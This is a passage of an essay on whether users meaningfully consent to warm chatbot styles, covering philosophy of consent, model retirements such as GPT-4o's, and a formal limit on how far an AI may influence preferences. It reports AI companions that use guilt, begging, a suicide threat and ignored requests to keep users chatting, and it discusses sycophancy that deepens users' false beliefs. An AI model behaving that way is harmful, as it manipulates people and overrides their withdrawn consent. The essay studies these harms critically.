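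Like Carter, Chwang has to deal with approval that the act itself caused. When brainwashing changes a person's mind, he would give more weight to her earlier opinion. But children raised in a cult have no earlier opinion, because they grew into its values, much as children in ordinary families grow into theirs. Chwang answers that some causal routes to approval are legitimate and others aren't, and that brainwashing is illegitimate because it bypasses a person's reasoning. He admits that he leaves the line between legitimate and illegitimate routes vague.

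Mira is closer to the children than to a victim of brainwashing, since she had hardly any opinion about chatbot styles on day 1. Some of her approval came from reasoning, as when she noticed that talking things over helped her sleep, and some probably came from familiarity, which involves no reasoning. She may not be able to tell how much came from each, and Chwang's theory as it stands offers no way to work it out.

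Pope (2005), in *Monstrous Impersonation*, argues that consent-based defences of paternalism are "torn between incoherence and lacking moral force". Chwang largely avoids the charge of incoherence, but the charge of lacking moral force is harder to answer when the user would have approved no matter what the company had done.

### Glad on either path

The company might reason in advance that it is fine to give people the warm style because most who get it will be glad of it. Howard (2015), in *Transforming Others*, calls this "you'll be glad I did it" reasoning and examines it mainly in parents, whose decisions help form the child who will later judge them.

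In a supposedly true story, an old clown from the Fratellini family blessed his father for breaking his legs when he was a child so that he would walk comically. Even if the father had correctly predicted that his son would be grateful, almost nobody would accept that as a justification.

Howard's harder case is Stevie, a deaf baby whose hearing mother must decide whether to give him cochlear implants. If she decides against them, he will probably grow up valuing his place in the Deaf community and be glad of her decision. If she has them fitted, he will probably be glad of that. Either attitude would be reasonable. His mother can't justify refusing the implants by pointing to his later gladness, because she could justify the opposite decision in the same way.

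Howard's remedy is to consider how the person would feel after either choice. The prediction that someone will be glad of an act supports doing it if they will reasonably be glad and would reasonably have regretted the alternative. She applies this test to people's decisions about their own lives as well as to parents' decisions.

| Decision | If done | If not done | What the attitudes support |
|---|---|---|---|
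| Working on a paper instead of seeing a film | Glad | Regret | Working on the paper |
| Breaking the clown's legs | Glad, perhaps only because he has fewer options | Glad | Leaving his legs alone |
| Giving Stevie implants | Glad | Glad | Neither choice |
| Sending Milo, a bored boy in a children's book, to school | Regret | Regret | Neither choice |

Suppose two versions of Mira are identical on day 1. One gets the warm style, the other gets the neutral style, and by day 90 each is glad of the one she got. The company can't use the first Mira's approval to justify the warm style, because the second Mira's approval would equally justify withholding it.

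Some invented numbers show how little gladness tells the company in such a case. Suppose the warm style really is the better one for half of all users. Of those, 90% say after three months that they are glad they had it. So do 80% of the users who would have been better off with the neutral style. When a user says she is glad, the chance that warmth was right for her is

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 0.53

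The company has gone from 50% to 53%. If both groups were equally likely to be glad, it would have learned nothing.

The philosopher Elizabeth Harman, whose work Howard builds on, is more sympathetic to this reasoning. She thinks that expecting to be glad you did something is usually a good sign that you should do it, but not in certain conditions, such as when the gladness will come from attachment to someone. That exception could apply to a user who has become fond of her assistant. Howard replies that the problem is the prediction's incompleteness, not attachment. Even without attachment, you might be as glad of an evening spent on your paper as of one spent with an old friend. Howard's diagnosis fits Mira's case better. Even if Mira felt nothing for her assistant and had merely got used to it, her gladness wouldn't show whether she would have been just as glad with the other path.

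A company could fairly reply that nobody here regrets anything. That is a better position than Milo's, and if the two styles differ only in tone, the lack of regret may be enough. But Howard warns against concluding that Stevie's mother can't make a wrong choice. When attitudes don't settle a question, she says, people have to keep deliberating on other grounds. For an AI style, those grounds would include how often it misleads people, which a contented user may never find out.

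Howard doesn't dismiss approval just because the approved act helped cause it. She discusses a case from John Rawls in which a psychiatrist's treatment gives a patient a new philosophical belief, and the patient then endorses both the belief and the treatment. Rawls thought this endorsement was irrelevant, but Howard thinks its relevance depends on whether the patient has developed her own reasons, since every value has a causal history. So Mira's gladness could count for something if she can say what is good about the warm style without relying on being used to it.

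### Which Mira decides

So far, Mira's wishes at the start and end of her story have agreed. It is harder to know what to do if they conflict. Suppose that on day 1 she wrote to the company, "I don't want to get hooked on being flattered, so switch me to neutral on day 90, whatever I say." Then on day 90 she calmly tells the company to leave her settings alone.

Dougherty's *Fickle Consent* implies that the company should do what the user now says. In his example, Alfred has long wanted an earring and has arranged for a friend to pierce his ear, but that morning he loses his nerve. The friend knows that Alfred always regains it afterwards and will later say that the piercing would have been fine. Going ahead would still be wrong, because present dissent outweighs past consent and, if there is such a thing, future consent.

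Dougherty argues that present dissent should override an earlier decision because this rule serves people better than its rivals do. It lets them correct mistakes as they learn more. It is also easier to follow, because you can ask a person what she wants now, whereas finding out what she wanted last month depends on memory. Respect for Alfred's autonomy can't explain why his present dissent prevails, because his earlier decision was also his own. Nor can the present simply matter more than the past, since a promise binds Alfred even after he has changed his mind.

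On this explanation, the rule gives the later Mira the final say because people do badly when others can hold them to old permissions. She doesn't have to be wiser or more truly herself than she was before. Under the same rule, if Mira told the assistant on day 40 to stop being so chummy, the company couldn't refuse on the grounds that she agreed to it on day 1 or that she'd be glad of it by day 90.

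Dougherty requires the dissent to be "well-formed", and philosophers disagree about what that means. In Homer, Odysseus has his sailors tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens without steering towards them, and they rightly ignore his pleas because the song has driven him mad. Andy Egan suggested a variation with "Subtle Sirens", whose song leaves listeners calm but makes them care more about hearing it than about going home. Dougherty thinks the sailors must untie this Odysseus, since they would otherwise be holding a rational man against his will. An audience of philosophers voted 27 to 10 against his view.

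A warm style that gradually makes someone want more warmth is a very mild Subtle Siren, so those who voted with the majority might let the company carry out Mira's original instruction. But Odysseus had a wife, a son and a clear idea of what he would lose by following the song. Mira wrote her note before she had used the product. What she has learned since may be a good reason for changing her mind, so even someone who would leave Odysseus tied up could hesitate to hold her to the note.

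Sun (2025), in *Can Consent be Irrevocable?*, describes a real case with all three moments. Jessica was about to swing into a canyon on a rope and had told her boyfriend to push her if she couldn't jump. On the edge she begged him not to, but he pushed her anyway, and afterwards she was glad. Sun argues that he wronged her, whatever she said before or felt later, and doubts that fear makes a refusal count for less. Her argument concerns serious interference with people's bodies, and a chatbot's tone is a much smaller matter. But Jessica's gladness doesn't seem to settle whether he should have pushed her, and it is hard to see why Mira's gladness would settle her own case.

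John Davis, whom Chwang and Dougherty both cite, denies that respecting someone's autonomy always means following her current preferences. His main example is a living will, in which a person says how doctors should treat her if she loses the capacity to decide. Following it respects her precedent autonomy, which is her authority over a later time when she may no longer understand what she once wanted. When two preferences conflict, Davis looks for a third preference about which one to follow. A person may have formed this third preference before her competence declined, or may form it later as her competence grows.

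Mira doesn't fit either description. By day 90 she knows the style better but may understand the assistant itself less well. Her day 1 note and her day 90 message express opposite preferences about which Mira's choice should prevail. Davis's approach would help more if the two Miras agreed on a procedure, such as always trying the neutral style for a while before deciding.

Derek Parfit's example of a reluctant poet suggests another way to sort her wishes. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he imagines a man who, when young, most wanted to be a poet. The wish wasn't conditional on its own persistence, so he wanted to be a poet even if he later stopped wanting it. Now he is older and has no desire to write. Few people would say that he must write poems to please his younger self, even though the wish was strong and lasted for years.

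Most of what Mira wanted on day 1 was conditional in Parfit's sense. She wanted a pleasant tone for as long as she found it pleasant, so if her taste changes, nobody has let her earlier self down. Her wish not to get hooked on flattery is different, because she meant it to apply even if she later stopped wanting it. If even that wish has no authority over her now, as the poet's case suggests, she may still have a good reason to reread the note, because it might remind her of something she has stopped noticing.

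### Choosing a change in oneself

Mira may not be able to avoid all this by making her first choice with her future self in mind. The philosopher L. A. Paul has argued that some experiences make this impossible. These transformative experiences teach a person something she couldn't have known without having them, and they change what she cares about. Open for Debate's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021) gives the decision to become a parent as an example. Someone facing that decision can't imagine parenthood well enough to decide by what it will be like. Deciding by her present values ignores the person who will live with the result, and deciding by her future values means using a standard she doesn't yet hold.

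Richard Pettigrew's reply is that she can still choose rationally. She may not be able to imagine the experience, but she can estimate how likely she is to value it, partly from what has happened to other people. As for whose values to use, he proposes a weighted average of the values of her past, present and future selves. In a simplified version with two selves, the value of choosing a style is

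V = a × (how day-1 Mira rates it) + b × (how the Mira it leads to rates it)

where a and b are the weights and add up to 1. Say that on day 1 she rates warm at 6 out of 10 and neutral at 5. After three months with either style, she would rate the one she has at 9. With equal weights, warm scores 7.5 and neutral scores 7. The two later ratings cancel out, and her slight preference on day 1 decides. This agrees with Howard: when she would be equally glad on both paths, her gladness can't favour either. If the warm style left her at only 7, its score would fall to 6.5 and neutral would win.

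Unlike Howard, who asks only whether a person would be glad or sorry, Pettigrew needs to know how glad. His method assumes that the two later Miras use the same scale, and someone has to choose the weights. Another weakness is that a company could raise a style's score by making it better at delighting people who have got used to it, much as the system in Carroll and colleagues' example did well by turning Bob into a believer.

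Howard notes that experiences can shift a person's priorities in a small way, by making some considerations more noticeable to her, as when an evening with a friend reminds her how much she values friends. For most people, three months with a warm assistant is probably closer to that than to a transformative experience like parenthood. But Paul's problem may apply in full to someone who comes to treat the assistant as her closest confidant, and she can't reliably know on day 1 that she will.

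### When later approval would carry weight

What Mira approves of matters as much as how warmly she approves. Howard distinguishes accepting an outcome from endorsing the decision that led to it. If a father gambles his child's college fund on slot machines and quadruples it, the child can happily accept the money and still think the gamble was indefensible. Mira may likewise enjoy what the warm style has given her without thinking the company asked her properly. For her approval to make up for the flawed first choice, she needs to know how she came to like the style and which options the menu left out, and still not mind.

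The most useful evidence would be approval that persists after a break long enough for the neutral style to stop seeming cold. In the British trial, the gap in appeal between warm and cool models narrowed only over weeks, so an afternoon would be too short. Mira also shouldn't decide in the first few days, when missing the assistant she is used to could easily be mistaken for a considered judgement.

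A month with the neutral style also gives her time to get used to it. If she then stays with neutral, habit may again be the reason, so her choice doesn't prove that warmth was wrong for her. Going back to warm is more informative because it goes against her most recent habit. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 70% of the users whom warmth suits would go back to it, compared with 30% of the others. Starting from even odds, a decision to go back raises the chance that warmth suits her to 70%, whereas saying she was glad had raised it to 53%.

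After such a break, Mira could also roughly answer Howard's question about the other path, because she would have lived on it for a while. She might say that she would regret giving up the warm style because, for example, she thinks more clearly when she isn't braced for criticism, and she has learned to check the AI's advice with a friend. The company could reasonably treat that as fresh consent to the warm style from then on, given around day 120 by someone who knows what she is agreeing to. It wouldn't need to claim that she had consented on day 1.

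## Changing or ending the arrangement

If Mira goes back to the warm style around day 120, the company can treat her choice as fresh consent, but only while she can withdraw it. She may want to withdraw it because the assistant has given her bad advice, or just because she no longer likes the style. The menu lets her do so, but she may still find it hard.

### Why consent has to be revocable

Sun gives two arguments that consent can't be irrevocable. The first is about information. Suppose a designer offers you a dress for a gala in a year's time. After trying it on and learning everything about it, you know enough to agree to wear it today, but not to agree to wear it next year whatever happens, because by then you may be pregnant or have different taste. You can't learn this about yourself by researching the dress. Your agreement still counts until you withdraw it.

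Mira's position is a little worse than yours with the dress, because the style may be one of the things that changes her.

Sun's second argument is about bodily integrity. A woman asks her family to hospitalize her, even by force, if she ever becomes suicidal. When it happens, she begs them not to. Sun thinks the family may be right to go ahead, and that they don't violate her autonomy, since she can't govern herself at that moment. But they still infringe her bodily integrity. Her body is where her own experience meets the world, and she keeps a claim to protect it even when she isn't thinking clearly. Sun thinks nobody has the authority to give up that claim on behalf of her future self.

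This argument is hard to apply to a relational style. A chatbot's tone doesn't physically touch anyone, and Mira can close the app, while the woman in hospital has no similar way out. Sun also accepts that consent about property can be irrevocable, as when someone gives a present.

Two other parts of her reasoning do carry over. One is that withdrawing consent should require much less than giving it. Acting on someone without their consent can wrong them, while holding back usually doesn't, so it is safer to stop by mistake than to continue by mistake. If Mira tells the assistant to drop the endearments, that should count as withdrawing consent even if she is only in a bad mood.

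Consent requires more information when it is harder to undo. Sun compares a shop that takes returns with one where all sales are final. People can reasonably buy a sweater in the first shop without much thought. Mira's ten-second choice of style is defensible for the same reason, provided she can easily change it. If leaving gets harder with every month of use, she made a bigger decision on day 1 than the menu led her to think.

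### Trying to say goodbye

The smallest way to leave a chatbot is to end a conversation. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied how companion apps respond when users do this in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*. They first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots, using three datasets. Between 11.5% and 23.2% of conversations contained a farewell, depending on the dataset, and longer conversations were more likely to have one.

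They then audited six popular apps, collecting 200 replies to farewells from each. GPT-4o played the user, exchanging four pairs of messages with the companion and then sending a line such as "I think I'll log off now." Two coders judged whether the reply was emotionally manipulative, for instance by making the user feel guilty or by ignoring the goodbye. The rates were 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai, an average of 37.4%. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellbeing, produced no manipulative replies.

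These companions replied this way after only four messages, so the replies didn't depend on a long relationship. The audit can't show that anyone designed the replies. Users write many of the characters on Character.ai, for example, and some of the clinginess may come from how they wrote them.

To measure the effects, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 adults chat with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then send a farewell. The companion answered with either a polite goodbye or one of five manipulative replies taken from the audit. Participants could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people imagined getting one of these replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

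| Reply to the farewell | Further messages sent | Further seconds spent | Intention to quit the app (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Has one more thing to say first | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Complains that the user is leaving already | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Begs the user not to go | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

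All five manipulative replies kept people longer than the polite goodbye did. The largest reported increase was 14-fold, which sounds more dramatic than it is because people sent only about one message for every four participants after a polite goodbye. The most effective reply kept people for an extra minute and a half.

People who stayed usually still wanted to leave. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued, and in about three-quarters of them the person repeated that they wanted to go. Many were being polite, and one reassured the companion that it had been "more than enough". Statistically, curiosity and anger explained the extra messages, but enjoyment didn't. A company that took these longer sessions as a sign of satisfaction would therefore be wrong.

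The most effective reply, the promise of one more thing, was also among the least resented. People rated it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye, but it didn't make them more inclined to quit, so companies can't rely on complaints to detect it. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, it worked equally well after five minutes of chat and after fifteen. The experiments don't cover months of use. Guilt had no detectable effect on people new to the AI, but it might begin to matter over that time.

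### Leaving a companion

Chen and Hiniker (2026) looked at longer attachments in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*. They interviewed 16 people who had been in a romantic relationship with an AI when they were between 18 and 25. Thirteen also responded to diary prompts by sharing parts of their chat histories, including some of the companions' messages. Six of the relationships had ended.

One woman decided to delete Replika after her exams because she no longer needed its support. Its farewell made her "second-guess everything", but she still left. When she logged in again years later for the study, it told her it had missed her. A man who wanted to give up Kindroid, another companion app, kept going back, partly because its characters waved and moved their mouths when they talked. When another woman tried to break up with a possessive character on Character.ai, it replied that it would kill itself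 if she left. She knew it wasn't a person, but the threat scared her enough to put her off trying another AI relationship.

Other users wanted to keep the companion but change how it behaved. One woman objected that hers turned every topic towards sex, and it replied that their relationship had reached that stage and that sexuality was part of its nature. Another told hers to stop, and it apologised and then started again. This is a clearer failure of revocability than a companion's sad goodbye, because these women withdrew consent to one part of the style and the system continued anyway.

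Chen and Hiniker recommend that companions accept a break-up gracefully. Their study is good evidence that these things happen, but it can't show how often, because they recruited partly through online communities and by approaching people who had posted about their relationships, and participants chose which chats to share.

General assistants seem to use milder tactics to keep users talking. *Defining Relationship-Based Deceptive Patterns*, a position paper by Hiniker, Chen and colleagues, draws partly on the complete ChatGPT histories of 85 teenagers and young adults. It describes a common routine in which a chatbot praises the question, answers it and then offers something more, such as further ways to cook potatoes. The paper classes this as exploiting people's habit of keeping a conversation going, which seems harsh, since the offer is often useful and easy to ignore. It also doesn't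 report how often the routine occurs.

### The setting and the cost of changing it

Mira can easily withdraw her consent by switching to the neutral style, which takes a few taps. But people may still find the change emotionally hard to make. One of Hiniker and colleagues' interviewees disliked it when her companion begged her not to abandon it, and she sometimes pressed "regenerate" to get a different reply. Then she felt bad, as if she had erased what it said. Such a button protects users less than it appears to if pressing it feels like hurting someone.

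Difficulty in leaving doesn't always count against consent, though. People find it painful to leave a job or a choir they love, but nobody concludes that they were there against their will. If missing something invalidated consent, people could consent only to things they didn't care about.

A better test is whether the difficulty of leaving would exist if the company had behaved well. Mira would probably feel some sadness at giving up any assistant after three months, since separation distress rose at every level of warmth in the month-long British trial. She can weigh that sadness like any other reason. If the assistant pleads with her when she opens the settings, the company's product is making it harder for her to withdraw. She then has to resist pressure from the party that needs her consent, which is hardly fair dealing and is close to the controlling influence that autonomous authorisation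 rules out.

The extra attachment that a warm style produces is a difficult case. For many users it is part of what they enjoy, and it isn't a tactic used to stop them when they try to leave. But it makes the arrangement harder to leave, and the menu where they chose the style didn't tell them this. A company that knows this can't fairly defend poorly informed initial consent by saying that users are free to switch whenever they like.

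### When the company changes the style

Companies can also change or end the arrangement. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, September 2026) describes a Harvard study in which De Freitas and his colleagues examined two large updates. In February 2023, Replika abruptly removed erotic role-play after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about minors, and the change also affected adult subscribers outside Italy. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which many users found colder.

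The researchers classified 54,861 posts from Reddit forums about Replika and ChatGPT, covering the 30 days before and after each product's update. Negative posts rose from 13% to 38% on the Replika forum and from 20% to 33% on the ChatGPT forum. Some users wrote that their chatbot was gone or had become someone else. Among posts expressing such loss, about 20% on the Replika forum and 15% on the ChatGPT forum also mentioned mental health, in terms such as "depressed" or "can't cope". These terms are not diagnoses. The percentages count posts rather than users, so part of the rise in negative posts could come from unhappy users posting more.

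The GPT-4o case went on much longer. OpenAI removed the model for most users when it launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, but protests led it to bring GPT-4o back as an option within days. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts on X that used the hashtag #keep4o that month. About 27% expressed attachment to the model, and 13% described relying on it for work or other tasks. Many users objected to how OpenAI made the change. One wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to," and called this a basic right.

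Getting the model back didn't fully restore that choice. According to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026), OpenAI announced in early September that it might route some sensitive conversations to a different model, regardless of which one the user had selected. Later that month, the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the switch could happen in the middle of a chat. Someone who had picked GPT-4o for its warmth might therefore lose it just when she brought up something painful. OpenAI may have had good safety reasons for this, but a user who missed the announcement would have misunderstood what she had chosen.

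On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would permanently remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. OpenAI (2026) said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day and that it had used their feedback to improve the personality of newer models. It pointed people to the Friendly style and the warmth control. But Friendly doesn't stay the same either, since OpenAI retired the GPT-5.1 models on 11 March, according to its help page *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

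Some users mourned GPT-4o when OpenAI retired it. One woman told the BBC that she was in tears over the "death" of her AI husband, Barry (Small, *OpenAI Just Killed the ChatGPT Model*, 2026), and more than 21,000 people signed a petition to save the model. The campaign was still going in October, the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 reported in *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026). One supporter had proposed that OpenAI release the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, so that others could run it. Developers could still use some versions of GPT-4o through OpenAI's programming interface, but Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) reports that this access will end in January 2027.

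### What the protests can't show

Some people clearly grieve when a chatbot changes, but those who post about it may not be typical users. Lai's posts came from only 381 accounts, and Wu's much larger collection of 61,846 posts also came from people who used the campaign's hashtag. De Freitas told Boles that Reddit users are a self-selecting group and may have fewer friends offline. He expects average users to react less strongly.

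OpenAI's figure of 0.1% has the opposite bias. It counts only people who selected an old model over the default, so it misses anyone who liked GPT-4o but didn't switch to it. Even so, 0.1% of the 800 million users Simo mentioned would be about 800,000 people, far more than signed the petition. OpenAI doesn't say what total the percentage is based on.

The research on companions leaves a similar gap. *Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT* (Lee, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) studied only people who already had a close relationship with a general assistant. Participants found changes by the platform more disruptive than the influence of friends or public opinion, and some moved their companion to another company's chatbot. The study doesn't show how someone who mostly asks about recipes and work would react to losing a friendly tone. She might be annoyed for a day. Mira, who talks to her assistant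 most evenings, is probably somewhere between that person and the people in these studies, and nobody has measured how many users are like her.

### Whether choosing a style gives a claim to keep it

Many of the protesters thought OpenAI had taken away something that was theirs, but consent alone doesn't support this claim. A patient who consents to an operation permits the surgeon to perform it but doesn't oblige him to. Likewise, Mira's choice allows the company to treat her warmly but doesn't commit it to doing so forever.

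A claim could instead come from a promise. The #keep4o movement's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) accuses OpenAI of breaking public promises about how long the model would last and of failing to give "plenty of notice". If OpenAI made such promises, users who relied on them have a real complaint. Two weeks is also short notice for someone who has built her evenings or business around a product. Payment might also support a claim, but subscribers usually buy access to a service they know will change.

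I think reliance is the strongest ground for a user's claim when the company encouraged it. A therapist may stop seeing a patient, but she shouldn't disappear between appointments, because she invited the patient to depend on her. A company that designs an assistant to feel like a friend has similarly invited users to depend on it. This supports a claim to honest notice and some help with the change, but not to the same model for life, which could require a company to run every old system for as long as anyone loved it.

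Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *“Death” of a Chatbot*, report that no platform has deliberately designed how relationships with chatbots end. OpenAI's launch of GPT-5 is a small example of how little thought went into this. Wu notes that the company had GPT-4o write its own eulogy during the demonstration. The joke was harmless as one about software, but tactless toward people who were about to lose what they regarded as a confidant.

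The proposal to release the weights is clever because OpenAI would only have to let others keep the model running. But if the style harms some people, nobody could correct or withdraw it after the release.

### Removing a style because it is harmful

In its announcement, OpenAI didn't say GPT-4o was harmful. But it had earlier listed less "unhealthy" emotional reliance among GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o, and by February it faced lawsuits over the older model. *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits After GPT-4o AI Companion Linked to Mental Health Harms* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident database, counts eight lawsuits alleging that GPT-4o's overly affirming replies contributed to suicides and mental health crises. The entry says this prompted the retirement, but its summary is AI-generated and OpenAI gave other reasons.

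A company that concludes a style is harming people may surely stop offering it. A barman who refuses to serve another drink isn't overriding the customer's consent, because the customer's willingness to drink never obliged him to serve it. Users who were doing well with the style lose something, and they can reasonably call the decision paternalistic. But on Enoch's account, the authority that matters is over one's own life, and Mira can keep that without getting to decide what a company sells.

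The people most at risk from the style are probably also those whom its sudden removal would hurt most. The company helped to create their attachment, so it shares responsibility for their distress. But the distress doesn't prove that the style was good for them, since people can grieve for something that was harming them. The company has reason to act quickly if the style is encouraging users' suicidal thoughts, and more slowly if it mainly makes people a bit too fond of talking to the AI.

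The company should also give its real reason for the change. Mira may look for the same thing elsewhere if she is told that hardly anyone uses the warm style, but if she is told that it too often agreed with people who were wrong, she can reconsider the advice she took from it, including advice she has already acted on.

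## Safeguards that could make the choice count as consent

Some of the problems with Mira's consent arose in the menu, some during months of use and some in training, so a change to the menu alone can't fix them all. Safeguards exist for each kind of problem, but most help with only one kind.

### A better first choice

The easiest safeguard is to tell users plainly what a style may do to them over time. Based on the month-long British trial, the line under the warm style could read, "People who used a warm AI for a month became more attached to it. Their health was about the same as other users'. We don't know much about longer use." The company could add how often the style agreed with mistaken users in the company's own tests. If Mira read this and still picked the warm style, the company could fairly say that she had accepted some influence on what she would later want, as well as a tone.

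She would have to take the warning in, though, and she can't tell from an average whether she'll be one of the few who become very attached. Xin, Shen and colleagues (2026) add in *Are We Still Rational Actors?* that the risks of AI companionship build up through the relationship, so telling people once isn't enough. They recommend protection that continues during use, including what they call protective friction. This could be a reminder on day 30, when Mira has some experience to compare with the warning. They also suggest that AI companions can steadily dissolve people's ability to decide for themselves, which goes further than the British results. But a well-timed reminder makes sense even if users' reasoning is unaffected.

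A balanced menu addresses the steering. No wording is perfectly neutral, as the debate about framing showed, but a company can describe every style under the same headings, such as how it sounds and how often it corrected users in tests. It can also separate warmth from agreement by adding a control for how readily the assistant disagrees. Mira could then ask for both kindness and correction, and the company would learn whether she wanted warmth or agreement. The company would have to test that the control works, because training models to be warm has made them less accurate. Even a perfect menu does not address what happens after she makes her choice.

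It also does nothing for people who never open it. A neutral default would at least start them on a style that is less likely to make them attached. That wouldn't amount to consent, but the case for it is that a company without anyone's permission should begin with the option that changes people least. Some lonely users would miss out on a friendlier voice they'd have enjoyed. People would also come to prefer the neutral default as they got used to it, so even if most users kept it, the company would have no better evidence of what they wanted than it had before.

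Letting people try several styles also shows them how each one feels. But a majority of participants in the three-chatbot experiment chose the sycophantic one after trying all three. A trial could show people more if it included a mistake of their own. Mira might answer a few quiz questions, get one wrong, and discuss that answer with each assistant before choosing. She would see which ones corrected her. Researchers would need to test whether this changes what people choose. Even then, a ten-minute demonstration can't show Mira how she'll feel in three months.

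### Asking again, and asking later

Renewed consent after a month with the neutral style would help to separate Mira's judgement from her habits, but few people will volunteer for a month with an assistant they like less, and the company has little reason to suggest it. Imposing the break could be cruel to someone relying on the assistant through an illness or a divorce, so it would be better to offer it and let the user choose when to take it. The company could publish the share of volunteers who went back to their old style. This would be useful to people who never take a break, though volunteers may be less attached than other users. Asking everyone to reconfirm every month would be easier, but people would soon dismiss the message as they dismiss cookie banners.

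Renewing consent also doesn't change how the model is trained. If the company keeps rewarding its models for instant approval, Mira could renew her consent to a style that is becoming more flattering. One remedy is to train on delayed judgements. Suppose the assistant helps her write a difficult message to her sister. Two weeks later, the company asks her how it went and whether she'd want the same kind of help again, and trains on her answer instead of a thumbs-up from that evening.

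In the ratings of Claude conversations, approval fell when people had acted on a distorted judgement, so a two-week delay might help by giving more people time to reach that point. But it would do little about false beliefs that people still hold. Someone who wrongly thinks her colleagues are plotting against her may be even surer of it after two weeks.

The style has also had longer to influence a person by the time she gives a later judgement. Training on that judgement could reward a system for changing her preferences until she approves, the same problem that arises in the dynamic-reward model when a system serves whatever preferences a person ends up with. Users who left in disgust also probably won't answer the survey. When people can see the results of advice, delayed ratings are a better signal than instant ones, but the company still needs accuracy tests that don't depend on anyone's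 approval.

### A limit on influence

All these procedures try to improve a decision Mira makes. Another approach is to limit how much the AI may change her, whatever she decides. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) treat alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act in line with human values, as a matter of governing how people's preferences develop. They don't think an AI can avoid influencing its users, so they let it pursue its best estimate of a person's wellbeing only within constraints, including one they call bounded influence.

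The constraint compares two ways an AI could behave. The policy π is the one the company wants to use, such as the warm style, and the baseline policy π₀ is the one it uses for comparison. Each policy leads to a range of possible histories, written τ. At time t, the person's preferences are θₜ, and E stands for the average over those histories. The distance between the two paths at that time is

Δ_θ(t; π, π₀) = d(E_τ∼π[θₜ], E_τ∼π₀[θₜ])

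where d is some measure of how far apart two sets of preferences are. Adding up the distances from the start to the final time T gives the total influence:

J_inf(τ) = Σₜ₌₀ᵀ Δ_θ(t; π, π₀)

A policy is permissible only if

J_inf(τ) ≤ B and Δ_θ(t; π, π₀) ≤ δ_max for all t

B is a budget for the whole period, and δ_max is a limit that applies at every step.

Suppose a single number from 0 to 10 represents how much Mira wants warmth from an assistant, and the company estimates that number every 30 days. The company sets B at 5 and δ_max at 2. These figures are invented.

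| | Day 0 | Day 30 | Day 60 | Day 90 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mira with the warm style | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | |
| Mira with the neutral style | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | |
| Distance from neutral | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Mira with the company's usual default | 5 | 6 | 6.5 | 7 | |
| Distance from the default | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |

If the neutral style is the baseline, the warm style fails both tests, because its total of 6 is over the budget and its distance of 3 on day 90 is over the limit for a single step. If the baseline is the company's default, which is already fairly warm, the same style passes both tests easily, even though Mira's experience is identical.

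The choice of baseline determines the result, and measurement can't tell us which baseline to choose. Using the neutral style treats a cool assistant's effect on people as acceptable and tests only for further change. Using the company's current default treats that product's effect as acceptable, so the company could raise the warmth a little each year and pass every time. A third option is to compare Mira with how she would be without an assistant, but for an isolated person that could mean treating loneliness as the proper state. Kanwal and Tran accept that the baseline is a normative choice. They suggest a human tutor as a possible comparison in education, and they say that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate where someone's existing path involves harm, such as addiction. For Mira, the equivalent of the tutor might be a sensible friend, who could easily change her more than the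 warm style does.

Kanwal and Tran describe δ_max as a limit on how fast preferences may shift, but the formula limits how far apart the two paths may be at any moment. A style that pushed Mira's score from 5 to 7 in her first week and stopped there would never break that limit. The gradual rise in the table does break it, although her score never goes up by more than 1 a month. To limit speed, the company would have to compare the distance at each check with the distance at the previous one.

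The total also depends on how often the company checks. Measuring Mira every 15 days along the same straight path would raise the total from 6 to 10.5. Because the formula compares averages, changes that cancel out can go undetected. If half the people like Mira ended up at 8 and the other half at 2, the average would still be 5, and the measured distance from the neutral path would be zero. A company that cared about the few most affected users would have to look at them separately.

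Measuring the distance is harder than adding it up, because nobody can observe Mira's preferences directly. The company also has to estimate how they would have developed under the other style, using people randomly assigned to it. The British trial in effect did this for one preference at one point, by comparing how much each group wanted AI companionship after a month.

A real person has many preferences, though. Kanwal and Tran divide them into layers, from momentary wants through practical goals to identity and lasting values. To combine these into one number, someone has to decide how many points of growing fondness for emoji equal one point of caring less about friends. The meaning of a rating can also drift, so an 8 from Mira on day 90 may not mean what it would have meant on day 1. Kanwal and Tran suggest, among other things, comparing what people choose in a fixed situation. If 80%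 of users of the warm style pick the warmer of two replies, compared with 50% of users of the neutral style, the distance is 30 percentage points. This avoids the drifting scale but covers only the choices the company thought to test.

Bounded influence also treats good and bad changes alike. Mira might learn from a kind assistant that she can ask for help, or come to need praise before she can finish a task, and both would count toward the limit. Kanwal and Tran add a separate constraint on epistemic integrity, under which the AI mustn't be expected to worsen a person's factual mistakes where those mistakes shape what she wants. An assistant that confirmed Mira's false belief about her sister would break that rule even if it barely changed her taste in tone. They also require that the person, looking back at the end, isn't too dissatisfied with how things went. An AI could easily satisfy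 that requirement alone by changing the person, which is a good reason to combine it with a limit on influence.

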